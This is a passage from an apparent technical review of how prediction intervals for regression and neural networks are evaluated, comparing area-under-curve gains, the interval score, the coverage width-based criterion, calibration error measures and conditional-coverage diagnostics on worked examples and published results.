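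For the ten steel beams in the first section, the curves pass through these bandwidths, in millimetres:

| Beams covered | Narrow set | Wide set | Constant band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.47 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 2.20 | 2.49 | 2.40 |
| 9 | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 3.83 | 5.10 |
| Area under the curve | 1.60 | 1.64 | 1.78 |

The narrow set needs the smallest bandwidth to cover eight beams or more, but the largest to cover five.

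The area under the curve summarises all coverages in one number. Navrátil and colleagues prove that it estimates an average bandwidth: pick a test point at random, scale all the bands until its true value is just inside, note the bandwidth, and average over many picks. For symmetric bands with half-widths $b_i$ and errors $e_i$, this gives

$$A = \bar b \times \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|e_i|}{b_i},$$

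where $\bar b$ is the average half-width. Doubling every half-width doubles the first factor and halves the second, so the original scale drops out. For the narrow beam bands, the factors are 1.1 mm and 1.45.

### The gain over a constant band

For a constant band, the formula reduces to the mean absolute error of the predictions. The area therefore depends on the network's accuracy, even when the band carries no information about individual inputs. Two constant bands around different predictions have different curves, although neither band is better. Curves are comparable only if they share the same test values and predictions. Dropout and Laplace bands often have different predictions, because the mean of the dropout passes differs from the ordinary output on which a linearised Laplace band is centred.

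Navrátil and colleagues therefore compare each band with a constant band around the same predictions:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{constant}} - A_{\text{method}}}{A_{\text{constant}}}.$$

A negative gain means the method did worse than the constant band. A gain of zero is not necessarily a fault in the method, since the noise may be the same everywhere.

Their first example is a smooth random function with gaps in the training inputs. They fitted a Gaussian process and quantile boosting, which combines many decision trees to estimate quantiles. At a miss rate of 5%, the Gaussian process bands had an average width of 1.4, 36% narrower than a constant band around the same predictions, which had a width of 2.2. The boosting bands had an average width of 2.6, 53% wider than the constant band around the boosting predictions, which had a width of 1.7.

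Over the whole curve, the gains were 57.3% for the Gaussian process and −31.5% for boosting. However, the paper's formula gives −22.8% for boosting when applied to the printed areas (0.733 for boosting and 0.597 for the constant band), so one of the printed figures is wrong, though the gain is negative either way. The Gaussian process had an advantage here because the function came from a Gaussian process.

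The gain measures the band but not the quality of the predictions, so an inaccurate network with a high gain may have wider bands than an accurate network with no gain. Someone choosing a complete system should therefore still compare actual widths at equal coverage on the same test data.

### A correct band can have zero gain

The full area has a more serious problem. Take the example from the previous section in which half of the inputs have noise of standard deviation 1 and the other half have noise of standard deviation 3. At 90% coverage, the correct band is narrower on average than a constant one. At 50% coverage the order reverses:

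| Average half-width | Correct band | Constant band |
|---|---|---|
| 50% coverage | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| 90% coverage | 3.29 | 3.85 |
| Area under the curve | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The constant band does well at 50% coverage because it covers 72% of the quiet points and only 28% of the noisy ones. Over the whole curve, its advantage at low coverage exactly cancels its disadvantage at high coverage, so the correct band has a gain of zero. The gain is also zero whenever each error is the correct half-width times independent noise, as Navrátil and colleagues assume to justify rescaling.

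In general, the gain is positive if the band does not widen enough, so that the ratios of error to half-width are larger where the band is wider. In the example, a band only 1.73 times as wide at the noisy inputs has a gain of nearly 7%. The Gaussian process's gain of 57.3% therefore implies that its bands were too wide near the data relative to the gaps, at least for that one random function. The 36% reduction in width at a fixed miss rate seems better evidence in its favour than the gain.

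One of the paper's experiments, on data from the curve $x \sin x$ with added noise, shows the problem. Navrátil and colleagues included as an ideal a band whose half-width at each point is the actual error plus a tiny amount.

| Band | Area |
|---|---|
| Quantile boosting, tuned | 0.645 |
| Actual error | 0.779 |
| Constant | 0.819 |
| Quantile boosting, weak | 0.939 |
| Random half-widths | 1.108 |

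The band that used the actual errors came second, behind a real method. It covers every test value at a bandwidth of about 0.85 but almost none at slightly smaller bandwidths.

The same paper offers a remedy, a partial area that counts only the miss rates that matter for the application, such as those below 20%. Few people want a band that misses half of the values, so the partial area seems the better default. Navrátil and colleagues prefer the full range when nobody knows the application in advance.

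### Crossing curves

The beam curves cross, as do many real ones. Navrátil and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on 70 noisy points from a cubic curve, with no training inputs between −1 and 1. They estimated the posterior by variational inference and by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow simulation that many researchers treat as the gold standard. Only Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave bands that widened clearly in the gap, but variational inference had a slightly higher likelihood on test data.

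| Method | Gain, full curve | Gain, miss rates up to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | −4.3% | −45.3% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 6.1% | 72.7% |

The full gains differ by about ten percentage points and the partial gains by 118 points. The curves in and around the gap show why. At a miss rate of 70%, the Hamiltonian bands were wider on average than the constant band, because they had widened in the middle of the gap without yet reaching the true values there. At 20%, the Hamiltonian bands reached those values, and the constant band had to be wider than they were to do so. A test at a single miss rate would therefore have clearly favored one method or the other, depending on the rate chosen.

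In the test that includes dropout, recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, predict hourly traffic on an interstate highway. A network that learned its bands directly had a gain of 4.9%, one that also output a variance had 3.2%, and variational dropout had −4.0%. The first two beat their constant bands at miss rates below 20% and did worse than them at higher rates. Dropout stayed close to its constant band over most of the range.

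This is weak evidence against dropout, both because of the problem with the full area and because the result changes with the axes. Navrátil and colleagues also plot curves of "excess" and "deficit". Excess is how far a covered value lies from the nearer bound, and deficit is how far a missed value lies outside the band, both averaged over the test set. On those axes dropout had a gain of 15.5%, compared with 42.7% for the variance network and 75.5% for the learned bands. Dropout came last on both sets of axes, but whether it beat a constant band depended on the choice of axes.

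A single point on a curve can also mislead for reasons specific to the data. In a test on wine ratings, a weak boosting model predicted almost the same rating for every wine. Ratings are whole numbers, mostly between 5 and 7, so the model's miss rate dropped suddenly once the band was wide enough to reach the neighbouring ratings. At that one width, the model had the lowest combined cost of the four methods, even though it had the largest area under its curve.

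### The interval score

A miss rate treats a value just outside the band like one far away. The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, takes the distance into account. For a band from $L$ to $U$, a true value $y$ and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, it is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(L-y)\,\mathbb 1[y<L] + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y-U)\,\mathbb 1[y>U].$$

The interval score has the same units as the target variable. Researchers average it over the test set, and lower is better. At a target coverage of 90%, $2/\alpha$ is 20, so a miss by one unit adds as much as 20 units of width. A band of full width 10 that never misses scores 10. A band of width 4 that misses a tenth of the time, by 0.5 on average, scores $4 + 20 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 5$. The narrower band would score better unless its misses averaged 3 units or more.

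For the beams, the original narrow set scores 17.8 mm and the wide set 27.0 mm. With the multipliers that make each set cover nine beams, the scores fall to 5.9 and 8.4 mm. The widths are then almost the same, but the narrow set misses beam 8 by 0.3 mm and the wide set by 1.5 mm.

A score is proper if nobody can expect to improve it by reporting something other than the true distribution. For intervals, the equivalent term is "consistent", which Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, define as having the lowest expected score at the true quantiles. To see why this holds for the interval score, raise the upper bound by a tiny step. The width always grows by that step. The penalty shrinks by $2/\alpha$ times the step, but only when the true value lies above the bound. The change is therefore worthwhile as long as

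$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\,P(y > U) > 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P(y>U) > \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

At a 90% target, the true value exceeds the best upper bound 5% of the time and, by the same argument, falls below the best lower bound 5% of the time. This argument applies at each input separately, so the score doesn't have a loophole like the one in the full area. In the example with two noise levels, the correct band scores 8.25 at the 90% target and the constant band scores 10.53. At the 50% target, the constant band is narrower, but the correct band's score is still lower, and so better, at 5.08 compared with 5.38.

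Navrátil and colleagues point out that if the vertical axis of the trade-off curve shows the average miss distance instead of the miss rate, the interval score is proportional to a weighted sum of the two axes. At a 90% target, one unit of average miss distance counts as much as ten units of bandwidth.

Scoring every target level and combining the results leads to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast with cumulative distribution function $F$,

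$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbb 1[z \ge y]\big)^2\,dz = \int_0^1 \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_\alpha\,d\alpha .$$

For a single predicted number with no band, the CRPS equals the absolute error. Epidemiologists often publish forecasts as a set of intervals. A weighted sum of the interval scores, which Allen and colleagues credit to Bracher and colleagues, then approximates the CRPS. But the CRPS is a poor check on wide bands. If the forecast is a correct normal distribution, all the intervals with coverage targets of 90% and above together contribute only about 2% of the CRPS. Two methods can therefore have nearly the same CRPS and quite different 95% bands.

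The interval score does not require equal coverage, but it combines errors in a band's scale with errors in its shape, so a dropout band may score badly only because nobody rescaled it. When comparing methods, it makes sense to calibrate them all by the same rule first. *Fusion Gains Depend on the Implementation and the Calibration Target* (Deng and Wang, 2026) does this in studying whether a second data source improves prediction intervals.

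Their results also depend on whether they calibrated on whole groups of related records, such as days or patients, or on individual points. They tested four ways of combining the sources on 18 tasks. The four agreed about whether the second source helped on 3 tasks with group calibration and on 5 with point calibration. A procedure that used separate data to choose between one source and two did worse than the single source in 4% to 6% of runs with group calibration, and in 19% to 23% with point calibration for three of the four implementations. A statement that all methods had "90% coverage" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether the coverage is over groups or individual points.

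### The coverage width-based criterion

Khosravi and colleagues proposed another way to combine the two measurements, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC):

$$\mathrm{CWC} = \mathrm{NMPIW}\,\Big(1 + \mathbb 1[\text{coverage}<\mu]\;e^{-\eta\,(\text{coverage}-\mu)}\Big).$$

NMPIW is the range-normalised width from the first section, $\mu$ is the target coverage, and $\eta$ sets how steeply the penalty rises. Common values of $\eta$ are 50 to 100, according to *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025). If coverage reaches the target, the criterion equals the normalised width. Otherwise, it multiplies that width by a penalty. With a 90% target and $\eta = 50$, the multiplier is 1 at 90% coverage, 2.6 at 89%, 13 at 85% and 149 at 80%.

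The criterion jumps at the target, which makes small differences in coverage look large. With 1,000 test points, going from 900 to 899 covered values doubles it. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) describes two bands with similar coverage but very different widths. The narrower band had a CWC of 1.212 and the wider one 0.300, so the wider band scored better by a factor of four.

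Pinson and Tastu (2014) showed in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”* that CWC is not proper. In their example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the two ends, with density $12(x-\tfrac12)^2$. The correct central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983 and has a CWC of 0.966. Another forecaster chooses at random, giving the full range from 0 to 1 in 90% of cases and the single point 0.5 in the rest. Coverage is again 90%, because the full range always contains the outcome and the point never does. The average width is 0.9, so the random forecaster has the better CWC despite giving no information.

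The example counts equally against the simpler rule of choosing the narrowest bands at equal coverage, since both forecasters have exactly 90%. The interval score ranks them correctly, giving 0.983 for the correct intervals and 1.65 for the coin-flipper, because its point forecasts miss by 0.375 on average.

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014) published a second critical discussion in the same journal issue. Khosravi and Nahavandi replied in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”* (2014), where they examined how the criterion had affected their published intervals and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate them. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) still uses the CWC as its primary measure, on the grounds that it balances width and coverage.

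Wibbeke and colleagues give the best empirical argument for the CWC. They started with artificial predictions whose uncertainty was correct, then distorted the means and standard deviations by up to 10%. In 100 repetitions on each of 16 data sets, the CWC detected the distortions more reliably than any other measure. Most proper scores, including the interval score, often failed to detect them.

However, Wibbeke and colleagues counted only changes of at least 3%, which favours measures that change steeply. For normal errors and a 90% target, making every band 10% too narrow lowers coverage to 86%. The interval score then rises by 1.5%, below the threshold, while the CWC rises about sevenfold. A proper score is nearly flat around its best value because a slightly wrong band is nearly as useful as the right one. The CWC detects low coverage well, but Pinson and Tastu's example shows why it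 should not be used to choose between methods.

Schweizer and colleagues, who call the CWC hard to interpret, keep the interval score but increase its penalty for misses when coverage is clearly too low. They allow for chance variation, so with 1,000 test points and a 90% target, the increase starts only below 88.4% coverage. At 85% coverage, the penalty for each miss is about 58% larger. This is much milder than the CWC, but the increase depends on coverage over the whole test set, so the argument that the interval score is proper no longer applies once the increase takes effect.

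### Splitting the interval score

An average interval score does not show why a method did well or badly. Allen and colleagues split it into three terms:

$$\text{average score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{discrimination} + \text{miscalibration}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of one fixed interval, taken from the quantiles of all the outcomes and used for every input. It measures how hard the task is and is the same for all methods. (This interval differs from the constant band, which has a fixed width but moves with the predictions.) Discrimination is how much better the method's intervals would score than the fixed interval after ideal recalibration. Miscalibration is how much worse the actual intervals score than the recalibrated ones.

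Recalibration is the difficult part because each interval usually occurs only once, with one outcome. Allen and colleagues assume that intervals with higher bounds go with higher outcomes and fit the best quantiles that respect this order. They recommend at least 500 test points. The method cannot order two intervals if one lies inside the other, so the estimates are less reliable when many pairs are nested.

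They applied the method to eight kinds of prediction interval, none from dropout or a Laplace approximation. One data set records how many comments Facebook posts receive, with 8,190 test posts. All eight methods covered between 89% and 91% at a 90% target. Four of them were:

| Method | Coverage | Average full width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network, calibrated | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 |
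| Quantile network | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 |
| Random forest, locally scaled | 90% | 1.62 | 7.56 |
| Ridge regression | 90% | 3.72 | 12.59 |

Choosing the narrowest bands at roughly equal coverage would select the calibrated quantile network, but the uncalibrated one had a much better interval score even though its bands were 41% wider. The scores imply that values outside the uncalibrated network's bands missed them by about 1.3 units on average, compared with 2.5 for the calibrated network. The random forest had exactly the right coverage and fairly narrow bands. Its high discrimination shows that its intervals distinguished between posts, but high miscalibration gave it a worse score than either network.

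The decomposition is least certain for the two quantile networks because it could order only about 60% of their pairs of intervals, but their interval scores do not depend on that ordering. On a second data set, of bicycle rentals, the same two networks both had 90% coverage and widths of 0.59, but their interval scores were 0.93 and 0.79.

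## Why a band can reach its target and still be uninformative

The two networks on the bicycle data show that coverage and average width are not enough to judge a band. A band can reach its target coverage and still be too wide to support any decision. Its width can be unrelated to the size of the errors. It can also cover too many observations at easy inputs and too few at hard ones, so that it reaches the target only on average.

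### Too wide to decide anything

Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, study tutoring software that uses a model of student learning to choose exercises. A common fairness remedy removes the average difference between two groups of students from the model's predictions, which can make the predictions less accurate. Hounzinhin and colleagues estimate this loss of accuracy in advance and put an interval around it. On five splits of one data set, the measured loss fell inside the interval every time, but the intervals were one to two times as wide as the loss itself. An interval twice as wide as the loss and centred on it starts at zero, so it hardly shows whether the remedy costs anything. (Five splits are also too few to measure coverage.)

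Coverage is a poor measure of excess width because it levels off as bands widen. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% band that is twice as wide as necessary covers 99.9% of values, and one three times as wide covers practically all of them. On 1,000 test points, the first would miss about one value and the second none, so their measured coverage would be almost the same.

Excess width is easier to see at lower coverage targets. Doubling the width of a 50% band raises its coverage to 82%. In *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion* (2026), the 90% intervals from a Gaussian regression covered 94.0% of observations, which looks like a small excess, but the 50% intervals covered 75.6%.

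A more direct check compares the width with the spread of the outcomes. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) constructs 90% intervals for answers that are missing from two surveys. For wages, the intervals were 2.11 wide on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, the highest wage in an interval is about eight times the lowest. The middle 90% of the wages that people did report spans a range only 70% as wide, so quoting that range would give a narrower interval without any model. For body height, the intervals were 7.6 inches wide, or 59% of the corresponding range. (The wide wage intervals are not necessarily a mistake. People who leave the question blank may earn quite different wages from those who answer, and nobody can check coverage on values that are missing.)

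How narrow a band must be also depends on its use. *Reconstructing Missing Mandi Prices in North-East India with Regional Factors* (2026) fills gaps in the price records of mandis (wholesale produce markets). It counts an estimate as precise enough if its 80% interval stays within 15% of the estimate. A band can reach its target coverage and still fail this rule because prices are volatile. Rescaling can't fix this; only better inputs or more data might.

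### Widths unrelated to the errors

Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration test checks every quantile of a forecast. A tenth of the outcomes should fall below the 10% quantile, half below the median, and so on. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) showed that forecasts with random widths can pass this test perfectly.

In their example, the outcome $y$ is standard normal. The forecast is a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, centred at zero with scale $|z|$, where $z$ is another standard normal number drawn independently of $y$. The ratio $y/|z|$ follows a standard Cauchy distribution exactly, so each quantile of the forecast has the right share of outcomes below it. The 90% band has a half-width of $6.31\,|z|$ and covers exactly 90% of outcomes, even though its width is random and unrelated to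 $y$.

With random widths, the average half-width is 5.04, while a constant band needs only 1.645 for the same coverage. Random widths likewise make the average band wider than necessary whenever errors are most common near zero, because widening a band then adds less coverage the wider it already is. Varying the widths at random without changing their average therefore lowers overall coverage. Comparing a method with a constant band at equal coverage would expose random widths, and Kuleshov and colleagues wrote that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. The criticism applies mainly to studies that report a calibration curve and no widths.

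Levi and colleagues also tried this with a network trained on 50,000 points whose noise had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, depending on the input. They gave each prediction a random standard deviation between 1 and 10. After they recalibrated with Kuleshov and colleagues' curve on 6,000 separate points, nominal and observed levels matched almost perfectly, but the predicted widths were still unrelated to the real noise. They got the same result with a detector of cars and people in road scenes when they left the part that outputs the uncertainty untrained.

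Their alternative is to compare errors among predictions that claim similar uncertainty. Sort the test points by predicted standard deviation and divide them into $N$ bins of equal size. In each bin $j$, compute the root mean predicted variance, $\mathrm{RMV}_j$, and the root mean square error, $\mathrm{RMSE}_j$. The expected normalised calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_j - \mathrm{RMSE}_j|}{\mathrm{RMV}_j}.$$

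A constant band of the right size has an ENCE of zero, so Levi and colleagues also report the coefficient of variation of the predicted standard deviations, which is their spread divided by their mean. To see how the two work together, suppose that the predictions are exact, half of the inputs have noise of standard deviation 1, and the other half have noise of standard deviation 3:

| Predicted standard deviation | ENCE | Coefficient of variation |
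|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, matching the noise | 0% | 0.5 |
| 2.24 everywhere | 0% | 0 |
| 1 or 3 at random | 75% | 0.5 |

Only the first forecast has both a low ENCE and widths that vary.

On the road scenes, with a trained uncertainty output, the ENCE was between 13% and 25% for the four numbers that describe a box. Multiplying all standard deviations by one factor, between 1.1 and 1.2, reduced it to between 5% and 8%. Kuleshov and colleagues' recalibration curve did slightly better than this scaling on the box's position and worse on its size. So their method works reasonably well if the original widths are informative, but their test can't show whether they are.

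### Right only on average

Keep the two groups of inputs, with noise of standard deviation 1 and 3, and set a target of 90%. All three bands below reach it:

| Half-widths | Average half-width | Coverage, noise 1 | Coverage, noise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.85 everywhere | 3.85 | 100% | 80% |
| 1.64 and 4.93 | 3.29 | 90% | 90% |
| 2.04 and 4.22 | 3.13 | 96% | 84% |

The second row has the correct coverage in both groups. The third row is the narrowest band that covers 90% overall, but it undercovers the noisy inputs.

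This is because extra width adds more coverage where noise is low. At the edges of the correct bands, outcomes are three times as dense in the quiet group as in the noisy group, so moving a little width from the noisy group to the quiet one gains three times as much coverage as it loses. The surplus allows both bands to shrink slightly. Moving width continues to help until the densities at the edges are equal, at 2.04 for the quiet group and 4.22 for the noisy one. Choosing the narrowest bands at a fixed overall coverage thus favours methods that give hard cases too little coverage. The interval score avoids this flaw and ranks the second row first.

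Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, give four counterexamples of this kind, some much more extreme:

| Noise | Target | Full width, correct bands | Full width, narrower bands | Coverage of the narrower bands, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, up to ±1 or ±2 | 90% | 2.70 | 2.60 | 100%, 80% |
| Uniform, up to ±1 or ±2 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 100%, 0% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 or 2 | 95% | 5.88 | 5.79 | 97%, 93% |
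| Normal, standard deviation 1, 2 or 11 | 90% | 6.58 | 5.49 | 97%, 93%, 0% |

In the last row, one input in 19 has the very large noise. Giving those inputs a band of zero width around an arbitrary number reaches the target with the smallest average width, and makes the average band 17% narrower. The problem is worst when the target is low or when a few inputs are far noisier than the rest.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Azizi and colleagues found that coverage, width and the quantile loss (equivalent to the interval score) mostly agreed across their 17 real data sets. They suggest this was because the targets were high, the data may have contained few extremely noisy regions, and none of the methods was designed to exploit the measure. The last condition seems easy to break, since someone who tries many settings and keeps the narrowest bands that reach the target is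 exploiting the measure, even if unintentionally.

CLEAR sets a band's half-width with two multipliers, one for the estimated noise and one for the epistemic spread. It chooses their ratio by minimising the quantile loss and their overall scale by calibration. Because the two components vary differently from input to input, changing the ratio changes the bands' relative widths, which a single scale factor cannot do. On average, CLEAR's bands were 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than calibrated bands based on each component alone.

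More data may not fix coverage that is right only on average. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Assessment* that, for a calibrated constant band around a network's predictions, coverage at each input approaches a fixed value as the data grow. That value may differ from the target. In the two-group example, coverage stays at 100% in one group and 80% in the other, however large the calibration set becomes.

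The market prices from India show the same pattern in real data. The 80% bands covered 78.6% of prices overall, but a trader who relied on that figure would overestimate coverage where records are thinnest. Coverage was only 70.1% in the state of Manipur and 70.7% in Bihar. In a separate test, it was about 65% to 67% in Meghalaya and Manipur for weeks at least nine weeks from a reported price.

### Dropout and the bootstrap on simulated data

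Real data do not contain the true function, so Haußmann and colleagues focus on uncertainty about observations. Sluijterman and colleagues simulate the data instead, so they know both the function and the noise.

Their earlier example of a line through the origin showed that a correct function band may cover everything in one data set and almost nothing in another. They therefore simulate 100 data sets, retrain on each, and measure coverage at each input across the repetitions. For a function band with bounds $L_j$ and $U_j$ in simulation $j$, this is

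$$C(x) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\mathbb 1\big[L_j(x)\le f(x)\le U_j(x)\big].$$

They summarise the result with a Brier score, the average of $\big(C(x)-(1-\alpha)\big)^2$ over the test inputs. This equals the squared difference between the average coverage and the target, plus the variance of coverage between inputs. Ordinary test coverage shows only the first term.

They compared Monte Carlo dropout with the bootstrap, which trains many networks on resampled versions of the data and uses the spread of their predictions. Both methods assumed that the noise level was the same for every input. For dropout, they searched for a dropout rate and noise variance that made the 68% bands cover close to 68% of held-out training data. They note that with a single output, tuning these two settings can produce almost any coverage.

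The true function in the first three tests was $(2x-1)^3$, with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. In the first test, the inputs were evenly spread, the noise was constant, and there were 1,000 training points. Both methods' observation bands came very close to their targets of 80% and 90% in every simulation. The function bands did not, and at some inputs the 80% bands contained the true value in all 100 simulations, while at others they hardly ever did.

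In the second test, the noise grew towards both ends of the range. The bootstrap's 90% observation bands covered 86% on average and dropout's covered 83%, so comparing average coverage would favour the bootstrap. But the bootstrap had the worse Brier score, 0.011 compared with 0.005. Its coverage was too high at some inputs and too low at others, by about ten percentage points on average, judging from the score, whereas dropout's was consistently a little too low.

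In the third test, dropout looked better than it was. Sluijterman and colleagues drew 250 training inputs that clustered around −0.4 and 0.3, with few near zero. At a target of 80%, dropout's observation bands covered 83.1% of the test values and the bootstrap's covered 86.8%. But near zero, the bootstrap's function bands widened while dropout's narrowed. Over 100 repetitions, both methods had reasonable observation coverage, but dropout's function bands were unreliable between −0.2 and 0.1. Noise accounted for most of the observation bands' width, so the error in the function bands barely affected observation coverage, which is the usual test.

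The last test is more realistic. They fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to the Boston house prices and treated its predictions as the true function. A second forest, fitted to the squared residuals, supplied the noise variance at each input. They then generated new prices for the original houses. The results for 80% bands were:

| Method | Observation bands, Brier score | Average width | Function bands, Brier score | Average width |
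|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.034 | 0.796 | 0.147 | 0.378 |
| Dropout | 0.029 | 0.979 | 0.042 | 0.884 |

Observation coverage was slightly high but close to 80% in most simulations. But for almost every individual house, the band was too wide or too narrow.

Dropout has better Brier scores than the bootstrap here, but they are not good. An infinitely wide band always covers the true value, so at a target of 80% its Brier score is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Dropout's function bands scored slightly worse than this, at 0.042, and its observation bands scored only moderately better than 0.04. The bootstrap's function bands were much too narrow for many houses, and the score penalises bands that are too narrow more heavily than bands that are too wide, because coverage can fall 80 points below the target but rise only 20 above it. The Brier score therefore needs to be read alongside the band's width,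 just as ordinary coverage does.

Testing this way takes far more computation. With 50 bootstrap networks and 100 repetitions, one test of one method requires training 5,000 networks. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that only people who evaluate methods need to do this. It is also difficult to make the simulations realistic. They used only normal noise, and a random forest's predictions change in steps, which may make the housing function unusually hard for a network to fit. They propose a shared set of simulations based on the standard benchmark data, because methods can be compared only if they are tested on the same simulations.

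### No guarantee at every input

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is averaged over inputs, without assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showing that the same guarantee at each input would make the bands uninformative. If a method guarantees a given coverage at almost every input for every possible distribution, then its bands have infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero.

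Roughly, suppose the outcomes change only in a neighbourhood of an input $x$ so small that the training points almost certainly miss it, and that the outcomes there are now spread evenly over a range of a million units. The training data look the same as before, so the method produces the same band at $x$. To contain 90% of these outcomes, the band would have to be about 900,000 units wide, and the same argument works for a range of a billion. The exception is an input value that occurs repeatedly, such as a category, because the method can then learn from other cases with the same value.

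Barber and colleagues looked for a weaker guarantee that might be achievable. They asked for the target coverage, $1-\alpha$, in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A band trivially meets this requirement if it misses at most $\alpha\delta$ of all values, because even if all the misses fall in one group of share $\delta$, the miss rate there is at most $\alpha$. For example, a band with 99% marginal coverage has at least 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population.

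Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better than this when inputs are continuous. With normal noise that is the same everywhere, the band is 57% wider for groups of at least 10% and twice as wide for groups of at least 1%, which might be tolerable. With more extreme errors, the increase can be much larger, such as the factor of 3.9 on Tailor and colleagues' yacht data.

Useful guarantees are still possible for groups specified in advance if we compute a separate scale factor for each group from its own calibration points. In the two-group example, this would turn the constant band into the correct one. Each group needs enough calibration points, so very fine divisions are impractical.

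Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. At each input, their band uses the largest error quantile among the sufficiently large groups that contain it. The widths are reasonable if the collection of groups is simple compared with the number of data points. They measure simplicity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the collection can separate in every possible way. For balls in $d$-dimensional input space, it is $d+1$. If the dimension is too large (at least $2n+2$ for $n$ data points in one version of their result), the bands can again do no better than the trivial solution.

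Another option is to assume that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input. Coverage at each input can then approach the target as the amount of data grows. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes other relaxed guarantees, including one by Zhang and Candès that assumes the calibration scores follow a mixture of distributions.

Under the theorem, dropout or Laplace bands can still have nearly correct conditional coverage at every input on a particular data set. Calibration cannot guarantee this, so conditional coverage has to be checked separately.

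### Checks for each failure

The obvious check is to measure coverage separately for groups that matter to the user, such as states, patients' ages or distances from the training data. A second check, which needs no extra information, is to sort the test points by band width, divide them into parts and measure coverage in each. A third is the correlation between width and absolute error. The table shows the results of these checks for the two-group example, with an added band whose half-width is 2.62 or 7.86 at random and which also covers 90% overall. The last column is the average distance between coverage and target over the two noise groups, in percentage points.

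| Band | Coverage, narrow and wide bands | Correlation of width with error | Average gap by noise group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90%, 90% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Constant | only one width | undefined | 10.0 |
| Narrowest | 96%, 84% | 0.51 | 5.9 |
| Random | 80%, 100% | 0 | 9.6 |

Even for the correct band, the correlation between width and error size is only 0.51, because a band predicts the typical size of an error and individual errors still vary. The correlation is the same for the narrowest band, and would be the same if the half-widths were 1 and 1.01. It measures whether wider bands go with larger errors, but not whether the bands are wide enough. Coverage by width reveals the failures of the narrowest and random bands, but not of the constant band, which has only one width. Only coverage by noise group reveals all three failures, and in practice nobody knows the noise groups beforehand.

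In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the relevant groups are unknown. They simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the noise, and compared a calibrated constant band with a correct one on 1,500 test points, at a target of 90%. The constant band's true coverage differed from the target by 9.8 percentage points on average.

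| Check | Ideal value | Constant band | Correct band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap over clusters of similar inputs | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Correlation of coverage with width | 0 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| Worst coverage in any slab | 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Gap found by a classifier | 0 | 0.091 | −0.005 |

The clusters did not reveal the problem because they grouped the points by all eight inputs at once, so each cluster contained both quiet and noisy points. The correlation of coverage with width did not reveal it either, because the constant band has only one width.

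A slab is the region between two parallel planes in the space of inputs. The check searches many slabs, each containing at least a minimum share of the test points, for the lowest coverage. It flagged the constant band, but it also raised a false alarm for the correct one. Among so many slabs, some will have low coverage by chance, and the search selects the lowest. The coverage of a slab with 150 points, for example, has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. In Braun and colleagues' simulation, the false alarm persisted even with 50,000 test points. Finding the worst slab on one half of the test data and measuring its coverage on the other half would remove this selection bias.

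Their own check trains a classifier to predict, from the inputs, whether a band will contain the true value. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can do better than predicting 90% every time. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the band contains test value $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h(x_i)$ be the coverage predicted by a classifier trained on other points. The estimated average gap is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \operatorname{sgn}\big(h(x_i)-(1-\alpha)\big)\,\big(Z_i-(1-\alpha)\big),$$

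where $m$ is the number of test points and sgn is the sign. The classifier only has to sort inputs into those with too much coverage and those with too little. The held-out values of $Z_i$ then supply the size of the gap. A poor classifier finds a smaller gap on average, so the estimate is cautious, but a result near zero may also mean that the classifier was too weak. On eight real data sets, clusters recovered about half as much of the gap as modern classifiers did. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees.

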